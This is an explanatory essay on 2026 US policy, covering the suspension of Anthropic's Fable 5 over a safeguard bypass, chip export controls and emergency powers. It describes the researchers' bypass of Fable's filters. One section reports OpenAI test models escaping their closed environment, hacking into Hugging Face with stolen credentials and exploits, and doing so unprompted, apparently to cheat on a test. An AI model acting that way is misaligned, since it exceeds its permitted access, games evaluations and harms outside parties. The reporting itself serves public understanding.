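Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no facts to support this. Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the bypass only verbally, and that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable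 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers had in one case got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But when Anthropic ran the same task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

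These tests make it unlikely that the bypass gave attackers anything new, although Anthropic ran them itself and had an interest in the result. The government could still worry about other bypasses. Anthropic had said publicly that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, a method that unlocks most of a model's dangerous abilities at once, and outsiders had found a narrow one in three days.

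Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office, makes such assessments. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts did not share the alarm about Fable's original filters, at least by the end of the month.

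### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, takes these commitments from Lutnick's letter. In its own announcement, the company made further promises, including early government access to important new models and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more of programmers' harmless requests.

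Much of this went beyond repairing the bypass. The June order had invited companies to offer early access, and Anthropic promised it while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic might well have agreed anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and supports compulsory testing. But the voluntary system worked at its first real test because of commitments Anthropic negotiated while the government could keep its models offline.

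Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others could discover it. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale in May, they could at least have argued about the same question in June.

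### Doubts about the law

The letter's reach depended on treating the use of a model on American servers as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use its software remotely, as long as it gives them no technology or source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

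It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Model weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, but they never left Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some answers, such as instructions for breaking into a computer system, as technology. That would support requiring Anthropic to block those answers. But to justify barring every foreigner from using the models at all, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them.

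Lutnick cited two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The military intelligence power is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some reason to fear those countries, but finds no precedent for using the power against every foreign person. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), a bipartisan group of House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process required for the emerging technologies power.

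Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no law authorised the directive, and invoked the Berman Amendment, which stops presidents from using their emergency economic powers against informational materials such as books and films. A model's written answers are more like books than machine parts, although working attack code is a harder case. Lutnick cited export-control law, so Legion would also have to show that the amendment limits his letter. Legion also argued more broadly that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide questions of such economic importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. But Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

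These questions are harder to settle because Commerce did not publish the letter. The public learned its terms from Anthropic and from journalists who obtained a copy. Anthropic's customers, who lost a service they had paid for, had no official statement of reasons to challenge.

### The case for acting at once

David Sacks publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein recounts. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention such a request. If Sacks is right, the 90 minutes came at the end of a dispute that Anthropic already knew about.

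Speed matters because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a company cannot take back information a model has already given an attacker. An ordinary export rule takes months to write. Officials also have good reason not to make a working bypass public. But that does not explain why they told Anthropic so little, since the company needed the details to repair its filters.

The letter was also poorly suited to the danger. It placed no restriction on an American criminal using Fable, but it required a licence for a hospital in Canada. If Commerce wanted to take a defective product off the market, it had no law written for that purpose. The letter had that effect only because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered. Shutdown bills in the US and the UK would create a power designed for this purpose. Anthropic itself argues that the government should be able to block unsafe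 releases through a fair and transparent process, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), though hostile to the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

Urgency can justify a great deal on a Friday evening, but it is a much weaker excuse for officials having published no findings two weeks later, after they had met Anthropic's engineers and seen the tests.

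### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, a far more serious event than the one that had led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, on cybersecurity tasks in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages, and used it to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face probably stored the test's answers, then broke into its live systems using stolen credentials and a chain of further exploits. They did this without being told to, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began to contain it before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

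The Amazon researchers had coaxed Fable into a task that much weaker models could do, and nobody reported any harm. OpenAI's models attacked a real company on their own initiative, yet neither the voluntary review nor the June letter would have helped much against them. The executive order is about giving the government access before release, and the attack happened during internal testing. An export licence restricts who may use a model, which does little when the danger is the model's own behaviour and the people running it are mostly Americans.

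At the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. They approved a broad launch on 8 July, thirteen days before the disclosure. Their approval showed that they were satisfied with the release, but it did not cover how OpenAI ran its tests.

### A review system without published rules

The executive order's deadline passed on 1 August with no public sign of a framework. Two days later an official told reporters that the framework had been finished on time, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the cyber tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself.

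Axios reported some of the framework's leaked contents in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, companies must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials conduct the review, so no single agency is accountable for the result. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test more realistic, but by then the company has already spent most of the money and has a launch date in mind.

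The administration's defenders say that secrecy protects national security and that the framework will keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that officials might have good reasons to classify the tests, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction is sensible, because publishing a test helps a company or an attacker prepare for it, while publishing the procedure mainly shows whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's, which it could do without anyone outside knowing.

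The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The order's 30-day limit applies only to the period before trusted partners receive a model. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

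### Who declared the emergency and who could refuse

Lutnick declared the emergency himself. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter needs no such review and that this one had none. Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. Rasser objects that the process began with a competitor's private report and ended behind closed doors without independent validation, and that the outcome therefore depended on which chief executive could reach which cabinet secretary.

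The government owed no compensation, and most of the losses fell on Anthropic and on customers such as Legion, which told the court that the shutdown threatened its survival. The political consequences were greater. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. If so, foreign customers' distrust gave officials a reason to end the ban, which partly made up for the letter's lack of a sunset clause.

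The order had no end date, and its withdrawal is conditional. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic had refused the Pentagon and lost its contracts. Refusing Lutnick could have meant prosecution, so its only real alternative to obeying was to sue. It chose to negotiate instead. HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider doing the same, since negotiation may bring faster results than litigation. That is probably good advice for each company, but if companies follow it, the courts may never test the power. The voluntary review now depends on that power for much of its force. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied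 that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If the government sends a similar letter again, the company might be able to cut off foreign nationals without cutting off Americans, and the administration would then anger fewer voters.

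## US export controls on AI chips in the trade dispute with China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent Anthropic its letter in June, works mostly on hardware, deciding which chips companies may sell abroad and to whom. The US government has told chipmakers, its allies and China that the most powerful AI chips will not go to Chinese buyers. It has changed the terms at least six times since early 2025, partly because China found a way to make the commitment expensive to keep.

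### How the controls work

The bureau measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by linking many small chips.

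A seller needs a licence to ship chips above the threshold to China. The bureau also sets the standard for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve them. Officials can therefore allow sales by changing the review standard, without changing the threshold.

The Entity List names foreign organisations, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei, that need a licence to receive American technology, often including ordinary goods. Both kinds of control also cover products made abroad with American tools or designs, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

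The Biden administration introduced the chip thresholds in October 2022, saying they were meant to keep China from using American technology to modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since expanded the controls "in fits and starts" to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, both civilian and military, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

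| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023, because its links to other chips were slower |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, possible under licence since that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Prohibited in practice until December 2025, case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Prohibited in practice |

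The bureau can change these controls quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirements to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before it takes effect. The act also prevents courts from striking them down as arbitrary. A company can still argue that the bureau violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but few have tried. Congress had a sensible reason for the exemption, since a buyer who learns of a coming ban can stockpile for months. But the exemption also applies when the bureau loosens a control, which gives buyers no reason to stockpile.

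### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. Two days before the 15 May compliance deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months the rule was legally in force but unenforced, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

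Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the thresholds. In April 2025 the bureau told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the chip anyway, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. The deal was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for export licences. It also gave the Treasury a financial interest in approving sales that the controls were meant to prevent.

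### Rare earths and the truce

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets in car motors, missiles and much else. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks Ford had to stop a Chicago factory for lack of magnets. The United States responded in May by restricting the software that Chinese companies use to design chips, and lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to restore the supply of rare earths. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 licences were part of the same deal. His predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had said in 2023 that the United States did not negotiate on national security.

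On 30 September 2025 the bureau published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This closed a gap that let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. Nine days later China announced rare-earth controls that would cover foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of October he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in which China suspended its new controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, both for a year.

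The risk that listed companies would buy through subsidiaries was the same in November as in September, but by November keeping the rule would do much more harm. The emergency was real, because factories were at risk, but it was unrelated to the danger the rule addressed. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the harm from keeping a promise jumps from 2 to 30 by bad luck, whereas here China could increase the harm whenever it chose. The US government could override the rule just by publishing a notice in the official gazette.

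The truce's end date was a good feature, since the Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which moved the date to 10 January 2027. The notice, signed by one under secretary, classifies the change as "not significant" and states that the bureau, more than a year on, had not considered the public comments on the original rule. Officials from the two countries spoke by video the day after the filing. On 9 November China extended its own suspensions by two months, including that of export controls on 16 American organisations, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run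 Global Times, lists tariffs and port fees among the other suspended measures.

Because renewal is so easy and each government watches what the other does, the sunset now sets the date for the next round of bargaining.

### The H200 and the rules of late 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the sales. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing export applications for the chip case by case instead of presuming denial. It also capped shipments to China at half the number sold in the United States and required testing in an American laboratory before export. Because the chips come from Taiwan and enter the country for the test, the government could collect the 25% as an import tariff and avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

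Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 and more than three times the export-control threshold. An emergency explains this reversal less well than any of the others, because China was not threatening to cut off anything at the time and the announcement named nothing that China would give in return.

Nvidia earned a modest $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from licensed chips of the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them to China although it still had approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 18 November).

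That week the administration also tightened the controls. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally rent one in a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security held that remote use, including the use of rented computing power, was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves that view mostly intact and controls the chips instead. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing data centres above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts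 the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if they report. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, with comments to follow.

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that same day. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) links the rule to divisions in the administration over chip sales. The summit did not change the dispute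 over chips. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its separate suspension of some export controls on dual-use goods to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

### Sound bargaining or lost credibility

Defenders of the 2025 deals can argue that the United States gave up recent restrictions and kept the core of its controls. It had imposed the software restriction about five weeks before lifting it, and the Affiliates Rule about six weeks before suspending it. Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips to China. In return, carmakers and arms manufacturers got their magnets, and the United States gained time to build its own mines and refineries. Letting factories close to protect a rule about subsidiaries would have been hard to defend to voters. David Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's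 chief executive, add that selling China somewhat older chips keeps its developers dependent on American technology and denies Huawei a captive market.

One argument against is that China's October measures worked within three weeks, which gives it good reason to keep them in reserve. Companies on the Entity List also got at least 14 more months to buy through subsidiaries and build up stocks. Allies have less reason to make sacrifices, because a Dutch toolmaker asked to give up its Chinese customers can see that Nvidia is still selling to China. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from three summits with Xi in 2026 while Xi's position improved.

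Both sides overstate their case a little. The controls still have some credibility if China minds new ones, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Beijing badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls." The administration was also willing to issue a strict rule three days before a summit.

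I think suspending the Affiliates Rule was defensible given the facts of October 2025, because the harm was imminent, the concession had an end date, and China gave something comparable in return.

By contrast, no shortage forced the H200 decision, it has no end date, and it mainly brought the United States money from the buyers. A foreign government comparing the two decisions could not easily tell which controls protect American security and which the United States would lift for money.

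### Attempts to tie the president's hands

Congress has tried to take some decisions about chip exports away from the president. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped from the annual defence bill within days of the H200 announcement. In July 2026 lawmakers put three new measures into drafts of the next defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the measures in the final package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet voted on the package.

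The AI Overwatch Act, also from Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The ban is the stronger tool because, while it lasted, Trump could truthfully tell Xi that he had no power to offer Blackwell, which might make a threat over rare earths less useful. He would also be unable to offer it in a real crisis unless Congress agreed, but the ban's limited term reduces that risk.

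The 30-day window would probably do much less. The president can veto a resolution blocking a licence, so opponents would need two-thirds of both houses. Congress has had a similar power over foreign arms sales for decades and has never stopped one by passing such a resolution, although presidents have sometimes changed a sale to avoid a fight. With the window, Congress would at least learn about licences before the chips leave.

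Even a statutory ban depends on the executive to enforce it. When a law against the Chinese-owned app TikTok took effect in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that instruction for about a year while he arranged a sale. Nvidia would risk prosecution for illegal exports under a later president, but Apple and Google faced a similar risk and still carried TikTok.

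The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their own controls. Controls that exist in Dutch and Japanese law are harder for an American president to trade away. During the Cold War, the Western allies went further through a committee called CoCom, where exceptions to the shared embargo generally needed every member's consent. The MATCH Act would pressure allies to follow US controls without giving them a say in later US decisions.

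### What a chip can enforce by itself

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American audits.

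A chip can prove roughly where it is if it contains a secret key. A server at a known location sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and could not answer a Singapore server in under 17 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so faking a nearby location would require extracting the key.

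This works without an inspector at every data centre, but someone still has to investigate late or missing answers, which may only mean a slow network or a broken machine. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A processor in Malaysia passes even if a customer in Shanghai is renting it. The November rule addresses this gap through the seller's knowledge of its customers.

A stronger design would let the chip run at full speed only with a signed permit that expires, say, every 90 days. A smuggled chip would then slow down without any action by officials, whereas smugglers usually benefit when officials neglect enforcement. Buyers dislike the idea because their chips would also slow down if the permits were not renewed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches.

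Expiring permits would not bind the government that controls them. Whoever holds the signing key can issue a permit, and whoever can sign the chip's basic software can remove the check. If Nvidia holds the keys, the Commerce Department can authorise it to use them, much as it authorised sales of the H200. Permits might also make concessions easier. A president seeking to settle a trade dispute could unlock chips already in Chinese data centres within hours, with no factory orders or shipments for Congress to notice.

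If the key were split so that a permit needed signatures from the Commerce Department and, for example, a Dutch and a Japanese agency, no president could release the chips alone, and the hardware would enforce CoCom's rule of consent. Any of the three agencies could also block a justified release, so the design would need a rule for deadlocks, and the agencies would have to guard their keys for as long as the chips remained useful. The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act does not involve such keys. It would help the government find smuggled chips, but it would not change who decides whether chips can be sold.

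## Emergency powers in Germany and the United States

American presidents could trade away chip controls because Congress had left the decision to them. The power to set aside constitutional rules in an emergency raises the same problem on a larger scale. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution gave that power to the president.

### Article 48 and the end of the Weimar Republic

If something seriously disturbed or endangered public order, Germany's president could take the measures necessary to restore it and use the army to do so. He could also suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech, assembly and property. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign his orders. The president also had to tell the Reichstag, the elected parliament, about any measures at once and revoke them if it demanded. A separate law was supposed to settle the details, but the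 Reichstag never passed one.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic, used his emergency powers under Article 48 of the constitution 63 times in 1923–24 alone, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. In those years Germany went through hyperinflation, Communist risings and Hitler's failed coup in Munich. The republic survived these crises. The museum accepts that presidents did not always abuse the powers, but it calls the article a fatal flaw.

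In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag narrowly voted to revoke the decree, as it had the right to do. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared another election. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 to some 60.

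The Reichstag's right to revoke decrees was a reasonable check in principle. It failed because the president could dismiss the deputies who used it, so only they risked losing office by overriding him.

On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler's new government that suspended, until further notice, all seven rights that Article 48 of the constitution allowed him to suspend. The decree remained in force until 1945. The police used it to arrest Communist deputies, and on 23 March the remaining members passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, meeting the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. The act let the cabinet make laws, even ones that departed from the constitution, and was due to expire after four years. A Reichstag made up of Nazis and nonparty deputies who sat as their guests renewed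 it in 1937 and 1939.

Article 48 was only one cause of the Weimar Republic's collapse. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held most of the seats in the Reichstag, so it could not have formed a democratic government even if it had revoked every emergency decree.

### The Basic Law's answer

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, originally had no rules for governing during a war, and the Western Allies kept emergency rights to protect their troops. The Bundestag, the parliament, added such rules in 1968, despite large protests by students and trade unions who remembered Article 48. They now form a chapter of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* on the "state of defence", which applies when the country is under armed attack or faces an imminent one.

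The Bundestag declares a state of defence at the government's request. The declaration requires two-thirds of the votes cast, including at least half of all members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a standing committee of 48 members from both chambers can act for it, also by two-thirds. If an attack has already begun and neither the Bundestag nor the committee can vote in time, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment of the attack. The drafters thus addressed the objection that parliaments are too slow, without giving the chancellor the power to declare the emergency.

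Several other provisions block the methods that governments used between 1930 and 1933. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence. If its term would run out during the emergency, it continues until six months after the emergency ends, and the terms of the president and the constitutional judges are extended similarly. The committee may not impair the work of the Federal Constitutional Court, and it can change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary to keep the court functioning. The committee cannot amend the Basic Law, and the laws it passes expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends.

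Declaring a state of defence takes a two-thirds majority, but the Bundestag can end it at any time by a simple majority, with the Bundesrat's consent. A state of defence has no fixed end date, though, so a majority that wanted to avoid an election could keep it going. The remaining safeguard would then be the duty to end it once its conditions no longer exist, which the court could enforce.

The Enabling Act was passed by the large majority needed to amend the constitution. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids any amendment, however large its majority, that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, the division of the country into states, or the states' role in making laws. Other amendments need two-thirds of both chambers and must explicitly change the text of the Basic Law, whereas Weimar's parliament could depart from its constitution without changing the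 text.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has read Article 79(3), which protects the constitution's core from amendment, fairly narrowly. The 1968 amendments let the government tap telephones without telling the person concerned and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. The court upheld this in 1970, with three of the eight judges dissenting because they thought it violated the unamendable core. A difficulty with absolute limits like Article 79(3) is that nobody can change them if they prove too strict, which gives judges good reason to find that a disputed measure does not touch them.

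Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these rules are untested. When Covid arrived in 2020, the Bundestag used an ordinary health law to declare an "epidemic situation of national significance" by simple majority. The declaration let the health minister issue orders that normally needed the states' consent. It had no end date at first. From 2021 it lapsed unless the Bundestag renewed it every three months, and the Bundestag let it expire that November. The German emergency clause used most in practice is an exception to the constitutional borrowing limit.

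### The National Emergencies Act

In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) points out that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, whereas many other constitutions let a leader suspend rights directly. Congress has granted these powers freely. Little writes on the History channel's website that in 1973 a Senate committee found four emergencies still in force, the oldest of them Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

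A US emergency declaration unlocks powers in other laws but does little by itself. The president signs an order declaring an emergency and naming the laws he intends to use. There were 117 such laws in 2024, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a report by Congress's research service (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). Nearly 100 emergency provisions require only a declaration, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). No law defines an emergency, and the president needs nobody's approval to declare one (WBHM, *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*).

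In January 2025, President Trump declared a "National Energy Emergency" on the grounds that the country produced too little energy. Part of the Defense Production Act restricts how the president may invest in domestic industry but lets him waive the restrictions during a national emergency, and Trump did so. At the same time, his administration was blocking wind farms. Diamond reports that cancellations in 2025 removed at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind power, enough for almost ten million homes. Blocking new supply makes the claimed shortage hard to believe, but a court reviewing the waiver has almost no standard to test it against.

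Under the 1976 act, an emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The act also originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed the second check in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, it held that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that the president has no chance to veto. Congress then changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president who wants to keep an emergency in force can do so with the support of 34 senators. Germany, by contrast, requires a two-thirds vote to begin a state of defence.

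The effect was plain in 2019, after Congress refused to pay for Trump's wall on the Mexican border and he declared an emergency to fund it. Both houses voted twice to end that emergency, as the watchdog POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* notes, the first time by 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed both resolutions. The act also entitles members to a vote within a fixed number of days. In March 2025 the House avoided such a vote on the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada and Mexico by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session did not count toward the deadline.

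Congress has ended only one national emergency, the one over Covid, in April 2023. President Biden, who had already planned to end it a month later, signed the resolution.

### Tariffs and the Supreme Court

The emergency law presidents use most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets them block or regulate foreign transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and most American sanctions are based on it. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use it for tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over the trade deficit, which the United States had run for decades. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% within a week and to 125% the next day.

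The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on 20 February 2026 by six votes to three. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The law lists nine things a president may do to a transaction, such as blocking or prohibiting it, and none of them raises revenue. Three of the six judges added that Congress must clearly grant a power of such economic importance before a president can claim it, even under an emergency law. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains.

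The judges considered what the law allows in an emergency, without deciding whether a trade deficit is one, much as the judges in Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon argued over the meaning of "adversary" and "any person". Trump could therefore keep the emergency and look for another power to impose tariffs. He imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and in March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year in a message to Congress (reproduced in congress.wiki, 2026). But the ruling limited him more than the quick replacement suggests, because the new law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

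The final decision also came late. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in place during the appeals, and by February the government had collected more than $130 billion.

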